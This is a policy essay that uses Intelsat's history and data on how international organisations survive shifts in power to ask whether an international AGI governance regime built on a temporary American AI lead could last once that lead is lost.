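In 1960 AT&T, which handled almost all of America's international telephone calls, told regulators that it planned its own satellite system. It favoured satellites in medium orbits, which move across the sky, so each country would have needed expensive ground stations to track them. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) explains why this plan worried the government. Most calls ran between America and Europe, so AT&T had little reason to serve poorer countries, where the Kennedy administration wanted to win support against the Soviet Union. The armed forces also preferred geostationary satellites, which orbit about 36,000 km up and keep pace with the Earth's rotation, so simple and even portable ground stations can use them.

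President Kennedy committed the country to a global satellite system in May 1961, in the speech in which he also promised a Moon landing. The Communications Satellite Act of August 1962 gave the job to a new private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat. Telephone and telegraph companies could own half of its shares and the public the other half, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. Comsat later said that it had begun with no staff, money or facilities, only a mandate from Congress to set up a commercial system with other countries. It raised $200 million from investors in June 1964.

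Washington had not consulted those other countries before it made the commitment. It needed their consent, though not their technology, because foreign governments had to build or allow ground stations, and an international body in which each country had one vote allocated the radio frequencies.

### The interim agreements of 1964

European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. They negotiated as a bloc, and the United States insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. The governments reached agreement in August 1964, only two years after the American law.

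The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists the original quotas, which set each member's share of costs, ownership and votes. Comsat, representing the United States, had 61.0%. The Western Europeans had 30.5% between them, including 8.4% for Britain and 6.1% each for France and West Germany. Canada, Australia and Japan had the remaining 8.5%. Every quota would shrink in proportion as other countries joined, but the newcomers' original quotas could not exceed 17% in total. Comsat's share could therefore never fall below 83% of 61%, or about 50.6%.

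Comsat could decide ordinary questions alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, budgets and large contracts, required Comsat's votes plus another 12.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan could supply only 8.5, so at first some Europeans had to agree. But if members were deadlocked for 60 days over certain decisions about building the first system, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5 points. The Europeans could then delay those decisions but not block them, as long as Canada, Australia and Japan sided with the United States. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously, according to Forethought.

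Comsat also managed the system. *Statements of Committee II of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) describes Comsat signing contracts on Intelsat's behalf, from the purchase of satellites to the operation of tracking stations in Italy and Australia.

The Europeans accepted these terms largely because they were temporary. Members had to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the United States had to call a conference within three months of the report. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans could hope for better terms later. The American negotiators knew this and tried to make the interim period as long as possible.

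The temporary agreement partly solved a problem in Ikenberry's theory, that weaker states may refuse to commit if they expect the leader to decline. It let these states use the system at once and bargain again when they were stronger. In return, the United States controlled the early decisions it cared about most, above all the decision to use geostationary satellites. Intelsat launched its first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965 and covered the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Oceans by 1969.

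The promise to renegotiate had a weakness, because the interim terms applied until permanent ones took effect. Governments aimed to have the permanent arrangements in force by January 1970 but missed that date by about three years, and Comsat kept its majority in the meantime.

### Votes that followed traffic

The permanent agreements opened for signature in August 1971 and took effect on 12 February 1973. The main text, *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations, 1981), gave each government one vote in an assembly that considered general policy. A smaller Board of Governors ran the system, where a member's votes depended on how much it used the satellites for international traffic. No governor could cast more than 40% of the votes. A member that accounted for more than 40% of use still had to supply capital in proportion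 to its use, but the other governors divided its surplus votes equally.

If the board could not agree unanimously, an important decision needed the support of either four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all but three governors regardless of their votes. Opponents therefore needed more than a third of the votes and at least four governors to block it. Even with 40% of the votes, the United States needed three allies to do so, and had thus given up the kind of veto it still holds in the IMF.

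Under the accompanying Operating Agreement (1971), Intelsat reset each member's share every 1 March to match the proportion of all members' average daily charges that it had paid over the previous six months. Each member kept at least 0.05%. Members whose shares had grown paid those whose shares had shrunk, at a price based on the value of Intelsat's assets after depreciation and debts.

The table works through an invented example in which all the traffic is international and Intelsat's net assets are worth $500 million.

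| | Daily charges, first year | Daily charges, second year | Share, first year | Share, second year | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $80,000 | $88,000 | 40% | 35.2% | Receives $24 million |
| Britain | $24,000 | $30,000 | 12% | 12% | None |
| Japan | $10,000 | $20,000 | 5% | 8% | Pays $15 million |
| Others | $86,000 | $112,000 | 43% | 44.8% | Pay $9 million |
| Total | $200,000 | $250,000 | 100% | 100% | |

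American use grows by 10%, but total use grows by 25%, so the United States loses 4.8 percentage points of ownership and votes. This is a small case of relative decline, and the other members compensate the United States for it. Nobody has to approve the change, whereas an IMF quota reform can wait years for Congress to approve it.

The actual American share fell from 61% in 1964 to roughly 53% by the end of the decade as new members joined. It was about 40% when the permanent agreements took effect, about a quarter in the early 1980s and around a fifth in the late 1990s. The steepest fall in voting power therefore came from a change in the rules, while American companies still led the world in building satellites. The United States had promised in 1964 to renegotiate, and it had already made the early decisions it most wanted to control.

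Comsat lost its management role more gradually. It stayed on as a contractor for six years, first alongside a secretary general and then under Intelsat's own director general, until the contract ended in 1979.

### Contracts and rockets

European governments wanted work for their own industries as well as votes. The 1964 agreement required Comsat to buy the best equipment at the best price. Comsat was to try to spread the work among members in proportion to their quotas only when bids were comparable in quality, price and timing. American companies had far more experience, so this provision seldom helped the Europeans. Hughes built the first two generations of satellites and TRW built the third.

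The 1971 agreement did not guarantee the Europeans a share either. It required open international tenders and dropped the reference to quotas. When bids were equally good, Intelsat had to choose the one that would encourage worldwide competition. This might help a new European supplier, but only if it could match the best American bid.

Members could freely use inventions made under Intelsat's contracts in the Intelsat satellite system. The 1964 agreement made an exception for launchers, because rockets that carry satellites can also carry nuclear warheads. The Europeans could therefore learn through Intelsat to build satellites, but they still depended on the United States to launch them.

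France and West Germany ran into this problem with Symphonie, a pair of communications satellites they developed together. They had planned to launch them on a European rocket, Europa, but it kept failing and governments cancelled it in 1973, so they had to turn to the United States. According to Forethought's timeline, a presidential directive of 1965 had ruled out American launches of communications satellites outside Intelsat. The United States did launch the satellites, in 1974 and 1975, but on the condition that they were experimental and would not compete commercially with Intelsat.

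Supporters of a new European rocket, Ariane, used the dispute as evidence that Europe couldn't rely on American launches. European governments approved Ariane in 1973, and it first flew in December 1979. France had launched a small satellite on its own rocket in 1965 and had long wanted an independent launcher, so the American conditions were probably not the main reason for Ariane. But they made it easier to persuade partners such as West Germany, which might otherwise have been content to buy American launches. By trying to protect Intelsat from competition, the United States helped give its allies an alternative to American rockets. Intelsat used an Ariane to launch one of its satellites in 1983.

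The Europeans also won more freedom to build separate systems. The 1964 agreement had aimed at a single global system. Under the 1971 agreement, a member planning a rival international service had to consult the others about technical compatibility and any "significant economic harm" to Intelsat, but the assembly could only make recommendations. Eutelsat, a European regional organisation, launched its first satellite in 1983.

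### Private rivals and privatisation

The United States itself then undermined Intelsat's near-monopoly. American companies applied in 1983 to run their own international satellites, and President Reagan allowed them to compete in 1984. The first of these private rivals, PanAmSat, launched a satellite in 1988, also on an Ariane. The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened the same year and began to take Intelsat's telephone traffic.

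The United States would probably have allowed competition with Intelsat even if it had kept more votes. Its government was also breaking up AT&T and opening the telephone market at home, and had become sceptical of monopolies in general. But the American share of the votes had fallen to about a quarter, and this might also explain the change of policy if, as Keohane later remarked, states support organisations in which they have influence.

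Intelsat struggled to respond to competition because it had to charge all users the same price for the same service. When rivals forced prices down on busy routes, Intelsat had to cut them for poorer countries too, although it faced little competition there. Forethought gives this as one reason why developed countries stopped supporting the organisation. The end of the Cold War was another, because the United States no longer needed satellites to win over developing countries.

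In 2000 Congress passed a law that threatened to restrict Intelsat's business in the United States unless it became a private company. In July 2001 Intelsat transferred its satellites to a new company, and members received shares in it. Governments kept a small body, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (ITSO), to ensure that the company kept serving all countries without discrimination. ITSO's *Contribution from the Director General on ToRs 1, 3 and 5* (2025) shows that the organization was still reviewing its relationship with the company in May 2025, shortly before SES of Luxembourg bought Intelsat.

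Intelsat lasted as a public organisation for 28 years after the United States gave up its majority. This is good evidence that a regime can survive its founder's loss of formal control, but much weaker evidence that it can survive once the founder no longer wants it. Intelsat's function survived more easily than the organisation did. Countries can still buy satellite links from several companies, but no organisation of governments owns a global system for them.

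### Intelsat as a model for advanced AI

MacAskill and Hadshar, writing for the research group Forethought, argue that Intelsat's early years offer a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match the most capable people at practically all economically valuable mental work. A small group of allies could sign interim agreements quickly. Weighted votes would give the United States overall control, but major decisions would require large majorities, so its partners would have some influence. Members would invest in the project and receive access to the technology. MacAskill later wrote in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* that Intelsat was his preferred model.

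MacAskill and Hadshar base their case on how the United States gained by choosing to share a technology it could have developed alone. The United States reached developing countries years before the Soviet Union set up a rival system, and it steered the technology towards geostationary satellites. In their view, an AI project could similarly favour safe and useful applications.

MacAskill and Hadshar concede that the comparison with Intelsat has limits. AGI would matter more to armed forces than satellites did, so the United States might be less willing to share it, and export controls could make sharing illegal. They suggest restricting membership to close allies, or giving only the founding members full access. Governments have also been less involved in developing AI than they were in developing satellites. The United States depends more on its allies this time, especially for advanced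 chips from Taiwan and the Dutch machines used to make them. This gives the allies more bargaining power but could slow negotiations. They leave open whether an international AGI project is desirable, and how members could enforce an agreement against a member that had gained a decisive advantage.

They also acknowledge that the United States may be less willing to trade later influence for early control if it expects its dominance to grow. This is a serious problem, because the interim agreements of 1964 worked only while both sides expected the American lead to shrink. Allies that expected an AI lead to widen would have little reason to trust a promise of better terms later.

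The most obvious objection is that the military stakes were far lower for satellites than they are for AI. The United States could accept a minority of the votes because Intelsat mostly carried civilian telephone calls and television, while the armed forces built their own satellites for classified messages. Civilian and military AI are much harder to separate, since a model that helps a company write software may also help an army find weaknesses in an enemy's networks.

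Rockets are probably a closer parallel to advanced AI than satellites. They had obvious military uses, and the United States kept their designs out of the sharing rules and attached conditions to launches, even for close allies. If it treated its most capable AI models the same way, an organisation with Intelsat's voting rules might govern only the less important systems, and allies would have the same reason to build their own models that they had to build the Ariane rocket.

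## Survival rates and design features that absorb shifts in power

Intelsat was 37 years old when governments turned it into a company in 2001. International organisations that have ended lasted 23 years on average. The League of Nations, the IMF and NATO are famous because they were large or lasted, so they are a poor guide to how long such organisations usually survive.

### How often international organisations end

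The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni compiled a list of 561 organisations founded between 1815 and 2005. Each had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. She counted an organisation as dead if it had closed, merged, given way to a successor or shown no activity for ten years. By that definition, 218 (39%) had died by 2015. Another widely used dataset lists 200 of 534 organisations as dead, according to *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra et al., 2023).

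About half of the organisations that ended did so within 20 years of their founding. Their average lifespan of 23 years is misleading as a forecast because it excludes organisations that still exist. Of the 24 founded before 1900, 11 were still operating in 2015. The risk of ending was highest in the first three decades and levelled off at around 50 years.

| How the organisation ended | Number |
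|---|---|
| A successor replaced it | 61 |
| Members dissolved it | 58 |
| It faded away through inactivity | 48 |
| It merged with another body | 40 |
| Its founding treaty expired | 4 |

The five categories account for 211 of the 218 deaths. In nearly half of all deaths, another organisation took over, so at least part of the original organisation's function probably continued.

Deaths cluster around great upheavals. About 25% of existing organisations ended in the 1930s and 29% in the 1940s, compared with 5% in the 1980s and 18% in the 1990s. *What Kills International Organizations?*, a later article with data to 2016, also identifies outside shocks as a leading cause of death. The death rate was low during the gradual American decline that Keohane wrote about and much higher when the Soviet Union collapsed. However, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's model doesn't include the founder's share of power,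 so it can't show whether slow decline is harmless.

In her model, European regional bodies were about seven times as likely to end as global ones. Technical bodies were less likely to end than economic ones. Security organisations had the highest risk, but only if replacement by a successor doesn't count as death. Organisations with many members lasted longer, though this may be partly because successful organisations attract members.

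The IMF, the UN and the WTO are global organisations with well over 150 members each, so we would expect them to survive almost regardless of what happened to the United States. According to *The Death of Major International Organizations*, only 21 major international organisations have died since 1815, and the death rate is much lower among major organisations than minor ones. NATO's survival is more surprising, because it is a security organisation that restricts its membership.

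Some organisations also survive while doing very little. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) classes about 52% of international economic organisations since 1950 as alive, 10% as dead and nearly 38% as "zombies", which persist in name but show little activity. The Arab Maghreb Union, for example, stopped holding meetings in 1994 and resumed them in 2012. An organisation can also survive by replacing its original work with other tasks, which Gray treats as an exception to the three categories. The IMF did something close to this after 1973.

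### When members leave

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) argue in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* that states often leave an organisation as a last attempt to negotiate change. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, their study of withdrawals from 1815 to 2014, finds that a single departure may not affect an organisation's lifespan, but several departures raise the risk of its death. A regional hegemon's departure can prompt reforms that strengthen the organisation or bring members back.

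UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, fits this finding. The United States left at the end of 1984, which cut the agency's budget by about a quarter, and returned in 2003 after the agency had reformed its management. But a hegemon's departure may look harmless partly because hegemons usually leave bodies that matter little to them.

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States out of 66 bodies, 31 of them in the UN system. The 66 include the UN climate convention, the International Renewable Energy Agency, the International Law Commission and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. For the UN bodies, the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding as far as the law permits. The order sets no conditions for staying, so it doesn't look like a bargaining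 move. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) says the bodies no longer serve American interests.

Brett Schaefer of the American Enterprise Institute estimated that the 66 bodies received less than 3% of what the United States gave international organisations in 2023 (Bloomberg Government, *Trump’s Selective Exit From Global Groups Is Tamer Than Feared*, 2026). He called leaving the non-UN bodies "pruning around the margins" (Fox News, *Trump admin exit from UN, international organizations raises question of who’s next*).

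The United States has cut far more money from organisations it hasn't left than from those it has. The Center for Global Development, an American research group, counted 74 bodies, excluding development banks, with their own line in the 2024 US budget, totalling $4.0 billion. For 2026 the administration requested $1.0 billion for 25 bodies, though it said it might add more. Around the turn of the year the UN cut its budget by 7% and eliminated 2,900 posts. NDTV Profit's *Trump Withdraws US From 31 Bodies In UN, Already In Fiscal Peril* attributes these cuts largely to unpaid American dues.

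The withdrawals have continued since January. In September the United States gave notice that it would leave the Council of Europe's anti-corruption group, which only Russia and Belarus had left before, according to the Associated Press's *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (2026). It has also formally notified the UN that it is leaving the climate convention. OKDIARIO's *EEUU dejará la Convención Climática de la ONU en febrero de 2027* reports that this exit takes effect on 27 February 2027 and will be the first by any state.

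So far, no other state has followed it out of the climate agreements. Meia Hora's *COP30 fortaleceu multilateralismo, diz Corrêa do Lago* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Brazilian diplomat who had presided over the previous UN climate summit said no other country had left the Paris Agreement or asked to leave the convention. This is encouraging for the regime, since departures are most dangerous when several states leave. But less than a year has passed, and an organisation that loses its funding may take a decade to fade away.

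### Votes that adjust and reviews that don't

When a rule recalculates votes automatically, no member has to consent to losing them. The American share in Intelsat roughly halved this way. In the Council of the European Union, which works similarly, most decisions need the support of 55% of governments, together representing 65% of the EU's population, and the Council updates the population figures every year. Under the older system of fixed votes, France had insisted on having as many as Germany, which had over 20 million more people.

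The evidence for votes that adjust automatically comes from a few cases like these. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni left voting rules out of her data because she thought they were too hard to compare across two centuries. Intelsat's experience suggests a drawback, because a founder whose votes shrink automatically may also lose interest in the organization.

Scheduled reviews look like a milder version of the same idea, but their effect depends on what happens if members can't agree. In the IMF, the old shares continue, so the members they favour can wait. The UN Charter provided for the General Assembly to consider in 1955 whether to hold a conference to review the Charter. The Assembly agreed in principle to hold one at an appropriate time, but the conference has never met.

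### Agreements that end unless members renew them

If an agreement has an expiry date and talks to renew it fail, even the members who like the old terms lose them. Barbara Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, explained that governments might want this because they often don't know at the start who will gain most from an agreement. A limited term lets them find out and then renegotiate, which is worth doing if the uncertainty is large and new talks take little time and effort. It is less useful if outside events make it hard to tell how the agreement itself has worked.

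Her main example was the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. West Germany and Italy were reluctant to give up nuclear weapons permanently without knowing how the treaty would affect them, so the drafters set an initial term of 25 years. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, although the Soviet Union, which had drafted it with the United States, no longer existed. The deadline gave states without nuclear weapons some leverage, which they used to obtain a promise of a treaty banning nuclear tests and gave up when they made the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent.

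A simple calculation, separate from Koremenos's model, shows how long a term should be. Suppose renegotiating costs k, and each year that passes makes the terms fit the members' real power less well, which adds c to the yearly cost of keeping them. Over a term of T years, the average cost per year is

k/T + cT/2

As the term gets longer, the first part falls and the second rises. The total is lowest when T = √(2k/c). If k is 50 and c is 1, the best term is 10 years. If power shifts four times as fast, c is 4 and the best term falls to 5 years. Members should therefore prefer short terms when power is moving quickly, unless new talks are very expensive.

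Expiry dates seem less dangerous than they sound, since only four organisations in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data ended by expiring. This is only weak evidence, though, because most organisations have no expiry date. The interim Intelsat agreements were safer because they kept the system running while members renegotiated, but they also prolonged the American majority.

### Escape clauses

A government may want an agreement in most years but face strong pressure at home to break it in a few. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argued in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001) that trade agreements should let members temporarily suspend a promise, provided they face some penalty for doing so.

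Suppose cooperation is worth 1 a year to a government, or 10 in today's terms at a discount rate of 10%. In a recession, protecting one industry for a year becomes worth 12. Without an escape clause, the government breaks the agreement, because 12 is more than 10. If an escape clause lets it protect the industry for a price of 5, it gains 7 and keeps future cooperation worth 10. The price also stops it from using the clause in an ordinary year, when protection might be worth only 3. At any price above 10, it would do better to break the agreement.

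There is some evidence that escape clauses work in trade. Jeffrey Kucik and Eric Reinhardt found in 2008 that countries with laws allowing duties on dumped imports were more likely to join the WTO and accepted tighter limits on their tariffs. But an escape clause helps only if the state under most pressure can use it. Under the Bretton Woods rules other members could devalue, but the United States could hardly do so without destabilizing the whole system, so it broke its promise to exchange dollars for gold instead.

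Governments also have to give up something real when they use an escape clause. In 2018 the United States justified steel tariffs under the GATT's national security exception, and in 2022 it rejected a WTO ruling against them. It insists that each government decides for itself when its security is at stake. On that reading, a government gives up nothing by using the exception, so the exception can't separate emergencies from ordinary protection.

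### Informal influence for the strongest member

In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), Randall Stone argued that international organisations work by two sets of rules. The formal rules allocate votes and govern ordinary business. The informal rules let the leading state intervene when its most important interests are at stake, for example by pressing the IMF's staff and management to treat an ally leniently. Weaker members accept this because they get more say in ordinary business than their power would earn them. The leader has to use the privilege sparingly, or the others will stop valuing their votes.

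Stone's evidence includes IMF lending in the 1990s and early 2000s, when borrowers that mattered to the United States could get easier conditions or escape punishment for breaking them. This favoritism makes the Fund less consistent, but it gives a strong founder a reason to stay. It may help explain why the United States has stayed in the IMF and the World Bank while leaving dozens of bodies where it has no such privilege, although most of those were also small.

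Informal influence adapts badly to a change of leading state because it depends on personal contacts, a headquarters in the founder's capital and trust that the founder will show restraint. A rising state can't obtain these through a vote. If a founder uses its privilege openly and often, other members may also become less willing to tolerate it, even while the founder is still strong.

### Staff and assets that suit new tasks

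A capable secretariat can look for new work when the old work ends. Maria Debre and Hylke Dijkstra (2021) used survival analysis to test whether organisations that were larger or had more flexible rules lasted longer, and their clearest result was for large secretariats. Among economic organisations, Gray linked vitality to a secretariat's freedom to set policy and its ability to attract talented staff. Both findings fit the IMF, whose staff were ready to take on the debt crisis of 1982.

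Cause and effect are hard to separate here too, because governments give staff and freedom to organisations they already value. A large staff also needs a large budget, which makes an organisation vulnerable if a founder stops paying. An independent income offers some protection. The commission that controlled shipping on the lower Danube from 1856 collected dues from ships and could borrow from private lenders. After the First World War the victors removed Germany, Austria, Russia and Turkey from the commission but kept it running, because they all still needed a navigable river.

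Celeste Wallander's distinction between general and specific assets explains some of this pattern, since bodies with many purposes have more ways to stay useful. Organisations of copper, banana and iron ore exporters each had one narrow purpose, and all have closed. Yet some of the oldest survivors, such as the Universal Postal Union and the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, are just as narrow. Their work has always been needed, and few governments see a political advantage in obstructing the post. General assets, which can be reused for other purposes, probably matter most when the original need may disappear.

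### Rules that reassure at first and obstruct later

Weak states join a regime more readily if a strong founder can't rewrite its rules after they join. But the same protection makes the rules hard to change when power shifts and they no longer fit its new distribution. A founder therefore can't simply choose the most flexible design, which nobody would trust, or the most rigid one, which later members may abandon.

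A very high voting threshold reassures weak members and also insures the founder against its own decline. If a change needs a share q of the votes, any member or group with more than 1 − q can block it. Suppose the founder starts with 60% of the votes and the other members have 40%. A threshold of two thirds lets the others block changes if they vote together. A threshold of 85% lets smaller groups of them do so too, but it also lets the founder keep its veto until its share falls to 15%, instead of losing it at a third.

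The UN Security Council is extremely hard to reform because any amendment to the Charter needs the approval of all five permanent members. The UN enlarged the Council in 1965, but only by adding temporary seats, and Britain and France still have the vetoes they received in 1945. The veto helped persuade the great powers to join and has kept them in, but it has also left India, the most populous country, without a permanent seat. Consensus rules can be just as obstructive. Vindobona's *U.S. Foreign Policy in Transition* (2026) reports that Russia has used one to block the budget of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe since 2021.

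Rigid rules that limit the founder may also lead it to disable the institution that enforces them. Only a consensus of members could overturn a WTO appeals ruling, so the United States had no lawful way to correct rulings it considered wrong, and it disabled the tribunal. An easier way to overturn rulings might have prevented this, but it would also have made the judges less independent.

The best compromise is probably to make the adjustment formula hard to change but let its results vary, as Intelsat's members did. This reassures both sides, because the founder can't entrench itself and newcomers can't take more than the formula gives them. Such a formula is much easier to agree on at the founding. In the IMF today, every government can calculate before talks begin what it would lose under a new formula.

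### The cases compared

| Regime | How the founder's dominance ended, or its support changed | What survived | What helped | What hindered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concert of Europe | Russia lost a war and turned against the settlement | Conferences, but not the main rule | Low cost, habits of consultation | No duty to act |
| League of Nations | The United States never joined | Some technical work and the ILO | Separate specialised bodies | A commitment the Senate refused |
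| Fixed exchange rates | Relative decline, then a broken promise | A duty to consult | Little | No workable exit for the dollar |
| IMF | Relative decline, with uneven support | The organisation and its conditional lending | Skilled staff, informal influence | The 85% threshold |
| Sterling as a reserve currency | Britain lost its economic lead | A shrinking role for decades | Network effects, pressure on holders, foreign credit | Devaluations |
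| Dollar as a reserve currency | Relative decline | Most of its role | Network effects, large markets | Sanctions and tariffs |
| NATO | No loss of military lead, but growing doubt since 2017 | The organisation and the treaty, with its function in doubt | Reusable command, laws in Congress | European dependence on American forces |
| Warsaw Pact | Soviet collapse | Nothing | Little | Members stayed under coercion |
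| Trade regime | Relative decline, then obstruction by a strong founder | The organisation and most tariff rules | An arbitration clause others could use | Consensus on appointing judges |
| Trans-Pacific agreement | The United States left before it took effect | Most of the text | Provisions members could suspend | An 85% output rule, which they replaced |
| United Nations | Relative decline, then unpaid dues and partial withdrawal | The organisation and the Charter | Dues that follow income | A Charter that is nearly impossible to amend |
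| Intelsat | The United States lost its lead in satellites | The organisation until 2001, then the function | Automatic votes, a promise to renegotiate | Uniform prices |

The founder clearly lost its lead in only a few of these cases. The Warsaw Pact ended at once, Intelsat lasted until 2001 and sterling kept a shrinking role for decades. The regimes that remain most intact are those whose founder is still the strongest member, which seems to count against the claim that regimes outlast dominance. However, the table leaves out the technical bodies. France hosted the conference that founded the International Telegraph Union in 1865, and Germany proposed the postal union that followed in 1874. Both organisations outlived several changes of leading power, although neither founder was as decisive as the United States was in 1944.

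Twelve cases are too few to separate the effects of so many features, and the helpful ones are easy to pick out once the outcome is known. Founders also chose the features. The United States accepted Intelsat's automatic voting rule when it expected its lead to shrink and the military stakes were low, so those conditions may explain the smooth adjustment better than the rule does.

The cases aren't independent either. The United States was the founder or main sponsor of nine of the twelve, so one American election can change the prospects of most of them at once. Phillip Lipscy avoided some of these problems by comparing the IMF and the World Bank, which have the same founder and similar members but different rules, but few other pairs match so closely.

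## Could a regime built on an AI lead survive the loss of that lead?

The United States led in communications satellites long enough for Intelsat's members to negotiate two agreements. In AI, the most capable American systems are usually only months ahead of the next country's. A regime founded on that lead might soon have to survive without it. Its survival would depend largely on what the founder had offered the other members and how much that offer still mattered to them once they had caught up.

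### Proposals to turn a lead into institutions

Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, proposed a bargain in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of AI chips, keep them from rivals and use the resulting lead to gain military superiority. It would share the benefits of AI with a growing circle of countries that supported its aims. He hoped that even its main rivals would eventually accept the benefits rather than keep competing. Both the military threat and the offer of benefits depend on the coalition staying ahead.

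In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wanted to use the lead to buy time. He proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of development between companies, and cooperating with other countries. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes his view that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian rivals, so they should keep that lead as large as possible. If the rivals caught up without joining the slowdown, it would have to end.

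Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes four institutions that would support one another. Governments would make companies report and test their largest training runs. An international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would check the national rules. Only countries that met its standards could import the most advanced chips. The United States, its allies and the companies would train the most capable models in a joint project. The main inducement is access to chips. Belfield thinks governments could control it because many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while the goods that nuclear exporters control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

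Other proposals would share the proceeds of AI. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues suggested that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any profits large enough to be a noticeable share of world output. The promise costs companies little now because nobody knows who will earn them. But a company would probably earn such profits only if its rivals could not easily copy its products, so the promise would be worth least if followers caught up quickly.

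The engineer Eric Drexler's proposals rely least on one country's lead. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he expected advanced AI to take the form of many specialised services, which societies could use to strengthen their defences before anyone made a more dangerous system. In the talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he argued that AI could increase the world's resources so much that states would gain more by avoiding conflict than by fighting for a larger share. In later essays he added that states could use AI to build defensive systems and to check on one another without exposing all their secrets.

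Drexler's argument depends on how much governments value abundance. Suppose two rivals have 50 units of resources each, and AI will give them 5,000 each if they cooperate. One of them could try to seize 9,000 but would risk a conflict that leaves it with 50. If it values every extra unit equally, the attempt is worthwhile as long as the risk of that conflict is below about 45%. If it values each doubling of its resources equally, the limit falls to about 11%. A government that cares mainly about staying ahead of its rival would accept a much higher risk, as Joseph Grieco's objection to Keohane implies.

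In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose that middle powers pool their chips, researchers and data to build advanced models together, without the leading state. They argue that these countries must otherwise either depend on American or Chinese systems, which a foreign government could cut off, or avoid them and fall behind. They point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China.

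The middle-power project could survive the loss of the American lead because it would never have relied on that lead. Its difficulty is a shortage of computing power. In October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States together had computing power equal to about 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with about 1.1 million in the United States. The European Union planned five new centres with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. This would be a large increase, but American companies are expanding too, and by the proposal's own account, its members could not match those companies' spending in the short term.

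### How large the lead is

Estimates of the lead vary mainly because they measure different things. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single index and measures how long Chinese models take to match an American model's score. It makes the same comparison between closed models, which their developers keep on their own servers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies the method to hacking and computer security alone. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that the software organisation Mozilla compared models by the length of task they can complete.

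| Gap | Estimate | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China, general capability | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Since 2023 | Epoch AI |
| Closed and open-weight models, general capability | 4 months on average | Since January 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Closed and open-weight models, length of task | 4.4 months | Data to September 2026 | Tom's Hardware |
| Closed and open-weight models, cyber tasks | 6–7 months | 2026 | Barry |

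The four-month and seven-month gaps are not directly comparable because they cover different periods. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so it has some interest in reporting a small gap, but its estimate is close to Epoch's. That estimate applies to models running on large servers, and the open models that fit on a single machine are further behind.

Differences in test scores are harder to interpret. After DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a new model in September 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese shortfall at 3% on one set of tests, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. Stanford University's annual AI report had found a gap of 2.7% in the spring, according to Caixin Global (2026). But Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that by late November the best Chinese model scored 47 on another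 index and the best American one 65, a shortfall of 28%. New American models and a revision of the index each account for part of the change. Tests also differ in difficulty, and two models that get most answers right can be far apart on harder work.

Release dates may understate the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the lead because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. It also cites an estimate that the leading American companies have 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. That advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, but Chinese companies seem to recover half of that lead through distillation, training their models on the output of American ones.

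The United States leads China in AI by only seven months, but so far it has stayed ahead for more than three years. Every model at the top of Epoch's index since 2023 has been American. Chinese companies have reached each level of capability fairly soon after American companies, but by then the American companies have moved on, so the size of the gap doesn't show how long the lead will last.

### Why other states might wait

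In Ikenberry's theory, a leader that expects a short lead has reason to bind itself, but the other states have reason to hold out for better terms. How much they lose by waiting depends on how long the lead lasts.

Suppose a follower gets 2 units of benefit a year outside the regime, 6 if it joins now on the leader's terms, and 8 if it joins later as an equal. If the lead ends in seven months, a follower that waits gives up about 2.3 units, which its better terms make up within 14 months of reaching parity. If the lead lasts ten years, the follower gives up 40 units and needs another 20 years to recover them.

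The calculation assumes the terms a follower accepts today are permanent. A promise to renegotiate, like the one in Intelsat's interim agreements, would remove much of the reason to wait. It also assumes the follower knows when the lead will end. Chinese models have stayed months behind American ones since 2023, so a government that refuses to join until it reaches parity could wait for years.

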